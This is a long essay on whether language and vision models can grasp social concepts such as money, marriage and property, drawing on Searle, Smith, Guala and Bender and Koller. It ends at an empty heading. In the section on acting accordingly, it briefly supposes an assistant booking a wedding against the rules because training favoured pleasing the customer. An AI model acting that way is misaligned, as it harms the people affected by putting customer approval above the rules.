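# Whether Deep Learning Systems Can Grasp Social Abstractions

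## What makes a category social rather than physical

A social abstraction, or social concept, is a category whose members belong to it because of rules, agreements or recognition among people, not because of their physical make-up. Debts, marriages and property are social abstractions, but rivers and kidneys are not. AI researchers have begun to ask whether neural networks that learn from text and images can grasp such categories or only reproduce the words and appearances that usually go with them. The answer depends partly on the nature of these categories, which philosophers were debating long before language models existed.

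Someone can know every physical detail of a thing and still not know its social category. Two sheets of paper can have the same printed clauses and signatures when one is a contract that binds two companies to a sale and the other is a film prop. A dozen people around a table may be a government or a book club, and examining their bodies would not settle which. A driver who takes a passenger across town may be doing a friend a favour or running a taxi business, and the car, road and passenger can be identical either way. Whether money changes hands matters a good deal here, though the legal tests are more involved.

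### Brute facts and institutional facts

The most widely discussed account of social categories is the American philosopher John Searle's, which he published in a 1995 book and continued to revise. He starts by distinguishing brute facts, which hold whatever people think or agree, from institutional facts, which hold only because an institution exists. A car's weight is a brute fact, while its status as a licensed taxi is an institutional one. If all humans vanished, the car would weigh the same but would no longer be a taxi.

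Larue (2022) explains in *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* that people can make objective statements about things that exist only through human attitudes. Someone who takes a twenty-euro note for a fifty is wrong. Questions about institutional facts can therefore have correct answers, which is useful for testing a machine.

According to Searle's *Human Social Reality and Language*, a pocket knife, a pair of shoes and a car work through their physical structure, but money and the presidency of the United States work only as long as people collectively accept that a certain object or person has a certain status. The rule behind such a status has the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is the thing, person or act, Y is the status, and C is the setting in which the rule applies. Searle calls this a constitutive rule. A rule about which side of the road to drive on merely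 regulates driving, which people could do without the rule. The rules of chess are constitutive because without them people could move the pieces, but nobody could put a king in check.

A status also brings rights and duties, which Searle calls "deontic powers" and considers the purpose of having statuses. They give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they want. For example, a lecturer who has promised to give a talk has a reason to go even if they would rather stay in bed.

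### The formula at work on a banknote

When Searle applies the formula to American banknotes, X is any bill that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing has issued, Y is money, and C is the United States. Hindriks, in *The Social Ontology of Money*, quotes the example and corrects it. The Bureau only prints the notes; the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, issues them. A physical description could cover the printing, which a camera could record, but not the issuing, which only a body with the right authority can do. The X in this rule therefore already includes an institutional fact.

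Hindriks also splits the rule into two parts. A "base rule" gives the conditions that a particular currency must meet, such as the paper and what is printed on it. A "status rule" gives what follows once something is money: its holder can buy things and settle debts with it. In Larue's example, a dog looking at a dollar bill sees only paper and ink. A program that could pick out dollar bills in photographs would have learned somewhat more than the dog, but only some of the base rule and none of the status rule. It would also accept a good forgery, because whether a bill is forged depends on its origin rather than its looks.

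The banknotes carry a sentence declaring them legal tender for all debts. According to Searle, the officials who put it there are creating a fact by declaring it, rather than reporting one that already held. A chairman does the same when he adjourns a meeting by announcing that it is adjourned. Searle thinks people create and maintain all institutional facts by representing them as already true, even if nobody says so aloud. For example, a group that puts off every decision until Sally arrives makes her the boss by treating her as the boss.

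The formula "X counts as Y" can also be applied repeatedly, with the Y at one level becoming the X at the next. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, a certain sort of promise counts as a legal contract, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. Statuses also depend on one another. For example, an employer pays a salary into a bank account, and the employee pays tax out of that account. Nearly every noun in that description names a status, and a learner could hardly learn one of them without the others.

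### Statuses with nothing underneath

Coins and notes fit the formula well, but the philosopher Barry Smith argued that much of the social world does not, and Smith and Searle (2003) debated the point in *The Construction of Social Reality*. Smith argues that money in a bank account has no obvious X. A blip on the bank's computer disk records the money, but nobody can spend the blip. An IOU likewise records a debt without being the debt, and many debts exist with no paper at all. Smith also imagines a family that bought a Dutch painting in Amsterdam a century ago. The painting turned up in the family's cellar ninety years later, and investigators took another ten years to establish who owned it. If the family owns the painting today, it also owned it during the decades when no document recorded its ownership.

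Searle conceded that magnetic traces and credit cards represent money but are not themselves money. He did not think this refuted his theory. He replied that the formula had always been a mnemonic, not a definition, and that an act can create a status that outlasts it. For example, the obligation created by a spoken promise remains after the sound has died away. Searle's own example is a corporation, which exists once its founders have completed the act of creating it and does not need any physical realisation.

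Philosophers disagree about how much this reply weakens Searle's account. Hindriks finds it mysterious that people could impose a status on nothing, and suggests that money is, at least sometimes, a property of the person who has it rather than an object. Larue thinks Searle conceded too quickly, because bank records are stored on physical servers, and the money would be gone if all the banks lost all their records. On any of these views, though, a camera cannot capture a debt or a corporation. A photograph may show a signature or a head office, but these are at best evidence of the status.

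Smith also raised a problem about mistakes. Suppose a forger floods Albania with fake dollars and everyone there accepts them. The notes then count as dollars even though they are fake. Searle answered that people also accept general criteria for what a dollar is, and that these criteria override particular errors. In *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations*, Almäng thinks this answer is on the right track but too coarse. A genuine dollar that Albanian shopkeepers refuse because it is slightly damaged keeps its status as a dollar but loses its purchasing power, while the accepted forgery has purchasing power without the status. A thing's status under the rules can therefore differ from how people treat it, and a test that doesn't distinguish the two will not show which of them a model has learned.

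### Institutions as stable patterns of behaviour

A rival tradition, rooted in game theory, starts from behaviour and treats an institution as an equilibrium, a pattern of actions in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. *A Unified Social Ontology* (Guala and Hindriks, 2014) combines this idea with that of rules and illustrates the result with an invented story about two peoples, the Nuer and the Dinka, who graze cattle on opposite banks of a river. When the river dries up, either side could graze anywhere. The payoffs for any piece of land are as follows, with the Nuer's first in each cell.

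| | Dinka graze | Dinka stay off |
|---|---|---|
| **Nuer graze** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **Nuer stay off** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the Nuer and the Dinka both graze, they fight and get nothing. If each group decides by tossing its own coin, all four outcomes are equally likely and each group averages 1, no better than if it always stayed away. But both groups can see the old riverbed. Suppose it divides the contested land in half, and the Nuer graze only north of it and the Dinka only south. Each group then averages 1.5. A Nuer herder who began grazing everywhere would get 2 in the north and 0 in the south, an average of 1, so he has no reason to do it. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, because both groups tie their actions to the same outside signal.

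So far, the herders in the story have not needed the word "property". Guala and Hindriks then introduce it with two rules: land north of the riverbed is Nuer property, and if land is Nuer property, only the Nuer graze it. Together, these form a constitutive rule of Searle's kind. Without the word, they reduce to the rule the herders were already following, "if the land lies north, graze; if south, do not". They conclude that institutional terms save mental effort but are not needed to create the institution.

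Searle rejects the view that institutions are equilibria. Larue reports him arguing that rowers who keep time with each other are in equilibrium but have not founded an institution, and that property law in the United States came from federal legislation rather than from an equilibrium. There also seems to be a gap in the derivation of norms from equilibria. "The Nuer graze here and the Dinka do not" does not imply that the Nuer have a *right* to graze there, or that a Dinka trespasser has done wrong. In *The Normativity of Institutions*, Guala accepts this gap and argues that norms matter to institutions but are not essential to them.

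On Searle's account, a learner has to connect conditions to a status and the status to rights and duties, and keep track of those rights and duties even when everyone ignores them. On Guala and Hindriks's account, it has to learn who does what in response to which signal, and the institutional word is a convenient label for that pattern. Written records contain many such patterns, so this looks like the easier task for a system that learns from statistics. The accounts sometimes disagree about the correct answer, and anyone who includes such a case in a test is siding with one of them. One example is whether an old official currency is still money after hyperinflation, when people have switched to another means of payment. Most people would say yes, according to Hindriks, while Guala holds that it has stopped being money because it no longer works as money.

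### What social concepts are not

Numbers and causes are abstract, like corporations, but they do not depend on agreement. Seven would still be prime if every government declared otherwise. A concrete object can also have a social status, as a banknote does. A model that handles abstract words well in general may therefore still handle social ones poorly.

Artefacts are closer to social categories. People make chairs for a purpose, but a chair supports a sitter because of its shape. The hammer in Larue's discussion also works because of its shape, and a group can collectively assign it a function without creating an institution. An artefact's function can come to depend on social recognition over time. Searle imagines a tribe whose boundary wall physically keeps people out until it crumbles to a line of stones. The neighbours still stay out because they recognise the stones as a boundary.

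Understanding social concepts also seems to require more than knowing other people's minds, even though recognition is something people do. In one of Smith's cases, a murderer hides the body of a house's owner, falsifies the property register and convinces the whole town that the house is his. Although he counts as the owner, he does not own the house. Almäng adds that the actual owner may not know that they own it either. A system that correctly predicted the beliefs of everyone in town would still name the wrong owner.

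None of this sharply separates social categories from physical ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) gives the example of crowds, which many nineteenth-century writers treated as the model of a social object. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert hesitates to call crowds social at all, because many have no shared norms or commitments. Some philosophers deny that any criterion for the social exists. Contracts, ownership and public office are clear cases, but friendship is harder to classify because it carries expectations but no authority grants it.

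### How the models learn, and how researchers test them

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers split a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network predicts each token from the ones before it. After each round, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right token a little more likely. Developers then usually train the model further on example answers and ratings of its output so that it answers questions and follows instructions.

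The prediction step treats institutional and brute facts the same way. "The court annulled the sale" and "the frost killed the roses" are both strings of tokens. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) draws on Searle to argue that institutional context therefore tends to enter a model as incidental text, and that a model can imitate the language of a role without reliably tracking what the role changes. This may be true, but the training method alone cannot establish it, because a network can more easily predict the next line of a court transcript if it tracks who the judge is.

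Vision-language models learn from images as well as text. Some learn to match images with their captions by making the internal representations of true pairs more similar and those of false pairs less similar. Others convert an image into a form that a language model can process alongside a question, then answer in text. In both cases, the pixels can show what something looks like, but the model has to learn what it counts as socially largely from the words.

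Most of the evidence comes from asking models questions and comparing their replies with an answer key or with people's answers. This method works even on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, but models can use shortcuts, which are surface cues that usually accompany the right answer without making it right. For example, a model might label a ride commercial because the word "fare" appears. Careful tests change the status being tested while keeping the wording nearly the same, or change the wording while keeping the status the same.

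The other approach is to record the activity inside a network as it processes a text or an image, and search for internal features, which are patterns that vary with some concept. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from this activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Researchers can check by altering the pattern and seeing whether the answers change. This requires access to the network's internals, so outside researchers mostly study models whose developers have published the weights. Whether any such result would amount to understanding is a separate dispute, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still "deeply divided" on it.

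## What it would take to grasp a social concept

People who disagree about whether a machine understands marriage or money often mean different things by "understand". Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, show how this can happen even with the word "door". Someone might use the word correctly in sentences but be unable to point to a door. When someone with full arms calls out "door!", a listener who answers "yes, it is" knows what the word refers to but has missed the request. Sahlgren and Carlsson therefore distinguish between knowing how words fit together, knowing what they refer to, recognising what other people intend, and being able to carry out an action. In their view, critics of language models often go wrong by treating understanding as one thing that a system either has or lacks.

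Understanding can also come in degrees. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes that a system understands some property of a thing when it has an internal model that tracks real regularities in that thing, connects to it in a stable way and supports reliable predictions. A system that has only memorised its examples has no understanding in this sense, and most real systems fall between that and a compact model that works under many conditions. Freeborn also suspects that neural networks tend to have a "fractured" understanding, made up of many locally useful fragments rather than a few general principles. His examples come from areas such as geometry and games, and he leaves language models for separate treatment. But if the same holds for social concepts, a model could do well on one kind of question about marriage and badly on another, and a single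 score would not show the difference.

### Six tests

Six tests cover most of what people seem to expect of someone who grasps a social concept. They are in roughly increasing order of difficulty, and marriage can serve as the example for all but one.

1. Sort typical cases: a couple exchanging vows before a registrar are getting married, and a couple on a first date are not.
2. Sort cases where appearance and status come apart: two actors who exchange the same vows in a film do not become husband and wife.
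3. State the rights and duties that follow: in many countries, a widow inherits from her husband even if he left no will.
4. Say what would change if the rule or its recognition changed: if a country raised the minimum age for marriage to 21, two 19-year-olds could no longer marry there.
5. Apply the stipulated rules of an invented institution: if whoever ties a red cord to a boat is its "warden" for a week, and only the warden may lend it, then Ana, who tied one on yesterday, may lend the boat today.
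6. Act accordingly: an assistant that manages a registry office's diary does not book a wedding for someone whose divorce is still pending.

A model could sort the typical cases by relying on white dresses and the word "vows". A film wedding exposes these shortcuts because it has all the usual cues but creates no marriage. It also helps to test a real marriage without those cues, such as a couple in jeans who sign the register on their lunch break. Mistaken recognition is harder to test. Suppose a man has conducted weddings for years without legal authority, and everyone treats the couples as married. Some legal systems might uphold those marriages and others might not, so a fair question has to specify which law applies, which is the "C" in "X counts as Y in context C".

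A model can often state rights and duties by repeating a sentence that appears in thousands of documents, so questions that combine several rules are more informative. A tester might ask who inherits if a man left his wife, never divorced her and then went through a second wedding ceremony with someone else.

Tests that ask what would change also need to ask about brute facts, as a check. In *How do socially-constructed concepts work?!*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong pairs Christmas, which would disappear if people had no concept of it, with trees, which would not. A model that says the trees would vanish too may have learned only that hypothetical questions call for a change. Testers also need to distinguish cases where a rule changes from cases where people stop recognizing a status at all. If the minimum age for marriage rises to 21, a couple who married at 19 the year before normally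 stay married. If people stopped treating anyone as married, it is less clear what would remain, and philosophers disagree about similar cases, such as official currencies that nobody uses any more.

The invented institution guards against memorisation, since no legal textbook covers boat wardens. But it is also easier to reason about than a real institution, because the question states all the rules. A careful reasoner could answer correctly without knowing anything about how people lend boats or why they would want a rule about it.

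Acting accordingly is different in kind, because one can understand a concept without acting on it, or act in line with it without understanding it. A burglar usually understands ownership, which is why he waits until the owner is out. A dog that stays off the neighbour's lawn because of an electric fence does not. If an assistant books the wedding anyway, it may have failed to grasp what a pending divorce means, lost track of a detail in a long task, or been trained in a way that favoured pleasing the customer. Its behaviour matters in practice whatever the cause, since developers have already let a model run a small shop.

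### The argument that text is not enough

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against text-trained systems in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe it as perhaps the most influential argument of its kind. Its steps are roughly these:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. In symbols, M ⊆ E × I, where M is a set of pairs, each with an expression from E and an intent from I.
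2. Those intents are often about things outside language, such as apples or bears.
3. A text contains only the expressions, or "form". The intents and the things are not in it.
4. A learner who sees only one member of each pair cannot work out the relation between them.
5. A system that learns only from text therefore cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a hyper-intelligent octopus that taps a communication line between two people. The octopus knows nothing about their world, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns in their messages. Eventually it begins to pose as one of them. This works for small talk, but then the other person asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and the earlier messages do not help it answer.

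Sahlgren and Carlsson agree that an octopus that learned only from two people's messages would fail. They then imagine that it had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable and learned from twenty years of the world's web traffic. They think this octopus might well give useful advice about bears, although it still could not recognise one. Their reply concedes to Bender and Koller that more text, though it would improve the octopus's answers, would not connect its words to anything it could see or touch.

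### Why social concepts may be easier to learn from text

For social concepts, the third step looks much weaker. Suppose one person on the line writes, "I promise to give you half my fish tomorrow". The octopus has never seen a fish, but it has intercepted the promise itself, because sending those words to someone is a way of making a promise. The next evening it might intercept a complaint that no fish arrived, followed by an apology or an excuse. After enough of these exchanges, a good statistical learner could find that broken promises lead to complaints, that "I was ill" often ends the complaint, and that "I didn't feel like it" usually makes it worse.

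Much of institutional life takes this form. Legislators make statutes by adopting texts, judges decide cases in written judgments, and companies keep minutes of decisions that exist because someone declared them. If Searle is right that people create institutional facts by representing them as true, a large body of writing includes many of the acts that created those facts, whereas writing about bears only describes them.

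Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) claim in *LLMs grasp morality in concept* that language models already grasp social constructions such as morality, gender and race "in concept". On their theory, a concept is an internalised version of an external arrangement, such as the conventions for using a word, and it consists of relations between experiences. A child learns what "fairness" means by connecting it with effort, reward and what adults say about both, and then uses the word in ways that influence how others use it. A model forms its own connections during training and feeds text back into the world when people use it.

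If having a concept consists of having the right network of connections, it is rather easy to conclude that a good model of text will have many concepts, because text contains many of those connections. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition of meaning would not accept this theory of concepts. A model can also absorb what a society says and still get a question wrong. Pock and colleagues suggest that if a model judged it acceptable to help a friend spread fake news, people might read this as a sign of moral views that exist in society, rather than immediately correcting it. That may be a sensible way to study moral attitudes, but a model that said the film actors were married would be wrong, however many fans had written that they were.

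Text is also an imperfect record of institutions. The sentence "I promise to give you half my fish" looks the same in a novel as in a real message, and whether it is binding depends partly on facts outside the words. People write more about disputes than about arrangements that go smoothly, and they rarely write down what everyone takes for granted. A model might therefore learn a lot about contested wills and little about how most families handle inheritance.

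Freeborn thinks people should ask separately whether language models understand human language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world. The two questions are easy to separate for geometry, because a triangle has the same properties whatever anyone writes about it. They overlap for social concepts, because understanding the social world includes understanding how people use language to put each other under obligations.

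### The outside observer

Another objection to the argument from form is that a system may not need to take part in social life to find social concepts useful for prediction. The comment in *How do socially-constructed concepts work?!* describes an alien AI that only observes Earth. It would find the concept of a tree useful because things with trunks and leaves also tend to have roots and a certain kind of cell wall. It would find the concept of Christmas useful because many people behave unusually at the same time each year. For an observer who only predicts, the two concepts work in much the same way.

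Cultures set the age of adulthood differently, and there are exceptions, such as courts that give some minors the legal powers of adults. According to the commenter, the alien would more accurately predict who may sign contracts by modelling whether society considers a person an adult than by applying the age test. People use the category of adult when making decisions, so anyone predicting those decisions has to take it into account. The commenter describes this as a "map" exerting control over the "territory".

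If this is right, a system can learn, from the outside, a status that has no physical mark. But the alien watches the whole planet, while a text-trained model has only what people wrote down. The commenter also limits the claim to observers who never intervene. A model that drafts contracts or advises tenants does intervene, and its mistakes could change what people think the rules are.

Grasping a social concept such as ownership can take more than predicting how society will treat someone. In Barry Smith's example, a murderer passes as the owner of his victim's house. An observer could still identify the real owner, but would have to model what people would accept if the murder came to light, as well as how they behave now.

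### Borrowing a concept from other people

The argument from form also seems to demand more of machines than of people, who use many words they only half understand. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to believe it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints, but his belief is still about arthritis, which means he has the concept despite misunderstanding it. He defers to his community, especially doctors, who would correct him.

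The same reasoning seems to apply to legal words. A tenant might believe that only written agreements can be contracts. In many legal systems spoken agreements can bind people too, so his belief about contracts would be false. It would be odd to say he instead has a true belief about a private concept that covers only written agreements.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition, which philosophers call externalism, to language models. They start with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are not about anyone. Then they imagine Luke, who reads that sentence in a short article and texts it to a friend. His message is false, because Gödel proved this, but it is still about Peano. Luke has never met Peano and believes almost nothing about him except this false claim. His use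 of the name refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a similar example about trees. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, but one who points at an elm and calls it a beech has said something false. The word refers to beeches because of its history and because speakers defer to people who know the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a model's training data is more than bare form, because each word has a history that links it to things in the world. This history counts whether or not the model has access to it.

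On this view, whether a model can grasp a social concept depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, although they think that chatbots look much closer to Luke than to the ants. Members of a community might need to draw the right inferences from a word, but models should be able to learn these "word-to-word" connections. Members might also need to intend their words to refer to whatever other people use them to refer to. A child's intention can be implicit and quite minimal, and Mandelkern and Linzen warn against asking more of a machine, but it is unclear whether a model has even this minimal intention.

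They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. He communicates only through a text screen connected to his brain, which he gradually learns to use well. Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined the community and that his words refer to things he has never seen. However, one of the messages they have him send is "Get me out of here!" Izzy wants something and tries to get it by talking to people, and it is at least debatable whether a language model does this.

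Deference helps to show that a model's words may be about contracts. It does much less to show that the model grasps what a contract is, because a speaker can refer to something while knowing very little about it. Luke refers to Peano even though he could not answer a single question about him correctly, and a model could likewise refer to contracts and still fail all six tests. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words *have* a relation to the world, and they note that Bender and Koller asked whether a model could *learn* that relation.

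Legal words also favour the model more than tree names do, because judges and legislators partly decide what contracts are, whereas botanists discover what elms are. Judges and legislators make these decisions in writing, so a model trained on statutes and judgments has learned from the people the tenant would defer to.

Lederman and Mahowald consider a less generous view, on which a language model works like a library or a photocopier. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the machine made the copy by accident. A model's new sentences could get their meaning in a similar way if the model reliably preserves the relevant structure of the human text. Its correct statement about a widow's inheritance would then be no more a sign of understanding than a correct page in a library book.

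A library cannot, however, apply a rule that someone invented this morning. Lederman and Mahowald count the user's question among the human texts that give a model's words their meaning, so "warden" in the boat example could still get its meaning from the tester. But the model cannot have copied the conclusion that Ana may lend the boat, because nobody wrote it down. Lederman and Mahowald find a related difficulty for the library view in cases where models seem to invent names for newly created things. They argue that the simplest explanation of these cases is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions in some limited form. This is evidence that the model has such states only if a system has them whenever they explain its behaviour well, and philosophers disagree about that.

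### Doubts from before the current models

Some earlier critics focused mainly on the systems of their day rather than on what a text-trained system could ever learn. In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020), Lake and Murphy accepted that language software was good at predicting which words people find similar. One system they discuss, Latent Semantic Analysis from 1997, learned from 4.6 million words. It represented each word as a list of numbers based on the passages it appeared in, so related words had similar numbers. Lake and Murphy objected that such systems depended too much on patterns in text and too little on the goals and beliefs that people use words to express.

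"Word Meaning in Minds and Machines" (Lake and Murphy, 2020) lists five things that a person's knowledge of word meanings makes possible: describing a scene in view, choosing words to suit a goal, combining words in new ways (as in "apartment dog"), changing one's beliefs after being told something, and responding properly to instructions. The paper is not about social concepts, but several of its examples involve them. "That knife is in the wrong place" describes a visible scene, but the place is wrong only because of a custom about laying tables. Booking a flight from New York to Miami requires knowing what a reservation is as well as where the cities are. Many current models accept images, follow instructions and can use booking software, so the list no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it did in 2020.

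In an interview with the research group AI Impacts, *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis said that researchers did not know how to give computers basic common sense or how to represent the meaning of language and images. He did not expect deep learning to solve these problems without a major change of direction, and thought they would take decades even then.

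Davis also said he would be impressed by a program that could answer every question in a set of science questions designed to be easy for people and hard for computers, or by one that could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. "Startling progress" on understanding would change his timeline. Language models, which are still built with deep learning, now routinely answer questions about stories, so at least part of what Davis asked for arrived sooner than he expected. Questions about a story involving a loan can test whether a system knows who owes what to whom, but they are less useful for finding out how the system would behave if it owed the money.

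### The argument that understanding requires answerability

A different argument begins with the fact that social rules are norms, which means that people can be right or wrong in following them. Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, develops it for language in general, but it applies naturally to institutions:

1. The rules for using a word, like the rules of an institution, concern what people ought to do, and not merely what they usually do.
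2. To understand such a rule, someone has to take part in it. Participants can offer the rule as a reason, dispute whether it applies, accept correction and bear the consequences of being wrong.
3. Developers train language models to match examples, and nobody can hold a model to what it has said.
4. Language models therefore conform to social rules without understanding them.

Schlangen calls the two sides of this contrast "norm conformance" and "norm participation". His main example is a person who says "There is a tiger". The speaker ought to believe this, and also that an animal is present. If the tiger turns out to be a large tabby cat, the speaker has to take the statement back. An image-captioning program may produce the same sentence in response to the same stripes, but it cannot answer a listener who objects.

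Correction of this kind is very common. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of young children's early attempts to communicate led to some repair, where someone asks for clarification or corrects the attempt. Another study, across several languages, found a repair attempt roughly every 1.4 minutes of conversation. Sometimes the dispute is about the category itself. In 1893 the US Supreme Court decided that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although a botanist would call them fruit, and examining a tomato more closely would not have settled the question.

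Schlangen argues that a model could be accurate enough never to need correcting only if its training data contained a single correct set of norms, which exists in very few areas. "Weed" is one of his examples of a category without one. A gardener and a botanist may disagree about whether a plant is a weed without either being mistaken about the plant.

Schlangen wrote this when the newest widely available models were much weaker. The paper quotes a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, text-davinci-002, from May 2022. Current chatbots will give reasons when asked and often change their answers when a user objects. Schlangen allowed for this, writing that a system with a coherent set of norms that could explain itself and respond to corrections "would go some way" towards more meaningful language use. But a model's explanation may not describe what actually produced its answer, and a model that gives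 in to every objection is not really weighing them. A correction may also have no effect beyond the conversation. Pock and colleagues point out that learning and use are strictly separate stages for a language model, while people do both at once.

Schlangen says that a system cannot suffer the consequences of its commitments, so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility for them. This seems right as a claim about responsibility, but whether a system can be held answerable is a poor test of whether it understands. Legal answerability is itself a status, which a legislature could give an AI system tomorrow by making it liable for its contracts, as the law already does for corporations. This would not improve the network's understanding of contracts. Courts also often will not enforce contracts against a sixteen-year-old, who may understand them perfectly well.

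### Understanding an institution from outside

Anthropologists make the second premise harder to defend. A visiting anthropologist can learn who may marry whom in a village, what each family owes the other, and what happens when someone refuses to pay. She can do this without being eligible to marry anyone there or thinking the rules are good. It would be strange to say she does not understand the village's marriages.

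A defender of the premise could reply that she has been answerable to others somewhere. She has kept and broken promises at home, and she knows what it is like to owe somebody something. The villagers also correct her when she gets things wrong. On this version of the premise, understanding an institution requires having participated in some institution, though not necessarily that one. This version is more plausible, and it still seems to exclude language models.

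Whether a model is answerable for what it says depends partly on its training. Lederman and Mahowald report the view of the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that models can acquire a link to the world when human raters reward some answers and not others. On this view, the raters pass on a standard of truth by which the model's output can be correct or incorrect. This training makes the model answerable only in a limited way, since it cannot argue with the rater. But young children's answerability is also fairly limited at first, and nobody can say exactly when they begin to understand promises. If answerability comes in degrees, the argument can show that models understand less than people do, but not that they understand nothing.

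In *The problem of understanding social norms*, Brandl and Esken (2017) reject the claim that a basic sensitivity to norms requires no ability to read minds, and that some animals might therefore have it. They rely on Searle's theory of institutional facts and the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how people form intentions together. They also see no evidence that robots are social agents in the strong sense that requires an understanding of norms. But their conclusion concerns robots as members of a society, and the anthropologist's case suggests that a system might understand a good deal about a society without being a member.

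### A stronger claim about machines and social life

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, the same Smith who debated Searle about money, think that machines will never master social interaction at all. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, base this on mathematics rather than on norms. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A machine with general intelligence would have to match human intelligence.
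2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. This would require a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of that system.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the human nervous system is one.
5. General machine intelligence is therefore impossible.

They think the problem gets worse when people interact, because human societies are complex systems made up of other complex systems. They also argue that nobody could train a neural network to model human dialogue or ethics, because nobody could collect a representative sample of either.

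Even if every step were sound, the argument would not show that a machine cannot grasp marriage. The anthropologist and the registrar both grasp it by knowing a limited number of rules and having a rough sense of how people behave, without simulating anyone's nervous system. Institutions tend to make people *easier* to predict, which is one reason for having them. The second step is also the most doubtful, because a system might reach the same answers as a person by quite different means.

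The point about samples deserves more attention because learned patterns are likely to break down in unusual cases. But this prediction has a poor record so far. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) claimed that machine learning could not be extended to human dialogue, except in highly restricted contexts. Chatbots have since conversed with a very large number of people on almost any subject. One can still argue that these conversations fall short of full human dialogue, but they are not confined to narrow contexts.

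Landgrebe and Smith also contrast minds with money, whose value depends on observers. Treating a machine as conscious does not make it conscious. If grasping a concept requires consciousness, impressive answers are weak evidence that a machine grasps it, and so is the fact that users talk as though the machine understands them. The six tests measure only what a system can do with the concept.

### Which tests each argument could be right about

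The argument from form could be right about sorting cases when the evidence has to be seen or handled, and about acting when the action needs a body or a view of the room. A text-only model cannot, for example, look at a marriage certificate and notice that the stamp is missing. The argument is much weaker for stating rights and duties or working out the effects of a new rule, because these depend largely on connections that people have put into words. It is weakest for the invented institution, because the tester supplies all the rules in the question. Bender and Koller's defenders could say that a model that passes still does not understand, but they would no longer be predicting anything about its answers.

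An anthropologist who belongs to no institution in the village could pass every test except perhaps acting accordingly, so the argument from answerability is most useful for that test. A tester who took the argument seriously would look at what happens after a mistake. If the assistant books a wedding that it should not have booked, the tester would check whether it withdraws the booking, tells the couple and handles the next case differently. The argument may also apply to sorting a few contested cases, such as the tomatoes, where somebody with authority has to decide the answer and predicting the decision could not replace making it.

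If Landgrebe and Smith are right about samples, models should fail most often on rare combinations of circumstances and in open-ended dealings with people. These failures would occur when models have to sort cases where appearance doesn't match status, or when they have to act accordingly. Models should do reasonably well with standard forms and routine applications, which are the kind of restricted setting where Landgrebe and Smith have always accepted that models can work.

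## How language models and people represent abstract and social words

People are the obvious standard for judging whether a model grasps money or contracts, but they differ in how they use these words and sometimes disagree with philosophers. Psychologists have studied how adults sort institutional things, what they think of when they hear an abstract word, and how they rate such words on scales. Researchers have since given language models some of the same tasks.

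### What people count as money

Searle holds that an object is money because people collectively recognise it as money, while Guala thinks it has to work as money. In *Money on My Mind*, Guala, Noyes and Keil (2025) tested what ordinary people think, using groups of about 200 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. In the most informative study, participants judged eight objects that covered every combination of three properties: whether someone made the object to be money, whether the government and local norms recognise it as money now, and whether people actually trade with it. For example, a 500-dollar bill from the 1930s that now exists only in museums has only the first property.

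On a scale from 1 to 6, recognition raised the ratings by about 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 for use and 1.1 for original purpose. Recognition alone brought the average to 3.86, slightly above the midpoint of 3.5, while use alone (3.17) and original purpose alone (3.07) left it below. This favours Searle's account as a description of how most people think. But objects that were originally intended as money and still used as money scored 4.17 without any recognition, and about 42% of participants belonged to a cluster that treated use as sufficient. A test that marked their answer as wrong would fail a large minority of people as well as the models.

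People's answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In another study, participants read about "post-America", where the government has collapsed after a viral outbreak and people use cigarettes or shells to trade. Most firmly disagreed that an old dollar bill "counts as money in post-America", with an average rating of 1.57. But when the statement was "This is money", 37% gave the highest rating and 28% the lowest. The shorter statement omits the C in Searle's "X counts as Y in context C", so people have to choose the context themselves.

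Guala and colleagues found much the same split with an invented currency on a fictional island, so familiarity with dollars does not explain it. Across the two studies, roughly 40% of participants relied only on an object's current status, 25% only on its original purpose, and 30% on both. Whether participants had studied economics did not predict which they relied on.

### Children and experts

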